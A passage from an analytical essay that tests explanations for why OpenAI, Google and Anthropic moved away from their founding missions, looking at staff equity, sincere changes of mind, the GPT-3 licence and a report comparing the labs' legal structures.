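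Owning shares does not always turn employees against an ethical limit. Google pays many of its staff partly in stock, yet their protest in 2018 won a public pledge on weapons that lasted nearly seven years. At OpenAI in 2023, the staff were defending their jobs and a leader many of them liked, as well as their equity, and the directors had given them no reason to think the mission was at stake.

Investors don't always demand quick growth either. Sutskever's company, SSI, raised billions of dollars on a plan to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence.

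### Sincere changes of mind

OpenAI's leaders say they changed their methods because they learned more about what would serve the mission. They argue that publishing everything could help people misuse AI, and that commercial products give people access to it. According to ABC News, Bourgeois told reporters that OpenAI thinks it can best accomplish its mission by developing products, many of them free, that help people solve problems. The mission statement for 2021 reflects this view. In it, OpenAI no longer offered to "help the world build" safe AI and instead undertook to build and deploy it itself.

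If the changes were sincere, people should give the same reasons in private as in public, and should sometimes change course against their own interests. Sutskever meets the first test because he told his co-founders in January 2016, when OpenAI had no products or investors, that it should become less open as it got closer to AGI. MIRI meets the second because it turned against the technology it was founded to build.

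GPT-3 is the main case against this explanation, because neither concern about misuse nor concern about access explains why OpenAI gave one company an exclusive licence. OpenAI's earlier safety argument for keeping its models private later made it easier to sell them. Sutskever's email shows that he made the argument sincerely, but people tend to examine a belief less carefully once they profit from it.

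### Comparing the companies' legal forms

The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, published Lévesque's report on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. Lévesque uses the differences between Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to test whether legal form affects conduct, and finds that all three end up following the market.

This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that a better structure will keep a lab to its mission. It is less useful for choosing among the four explanations, because all three companies buy enormous amounts of compute, pay staff partly in shares and answer to investors, and any of these pressures could have produced the same result. The nonprofit labs only partly help to separate these pressures. AI2's researchers have no shares in it and it has not turned commercial, but it doesn't build the largest models. LawZero could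 be a better test if it ever needs compute on the scale of OpenAI's and tries to get it without selling shares.

The companies usually answer this kind of criticism by saying they don't have to choose between their missions and profit. OpenAI says its new structure ensures that the mission and commercial success "advance together". If so, a profitable decision is not evidence that a company has abandoned its purpose. But this argument could justify almost any profitable decision, unless the company says in advance what it would refuse to do for money.

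In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards, but it withdrew the promise in February 2026. But Anthropic also held back its first chatbot in 2022, which probably cost it a lot of money, so Lévesque overstates her case if she means that these companies always choose money.
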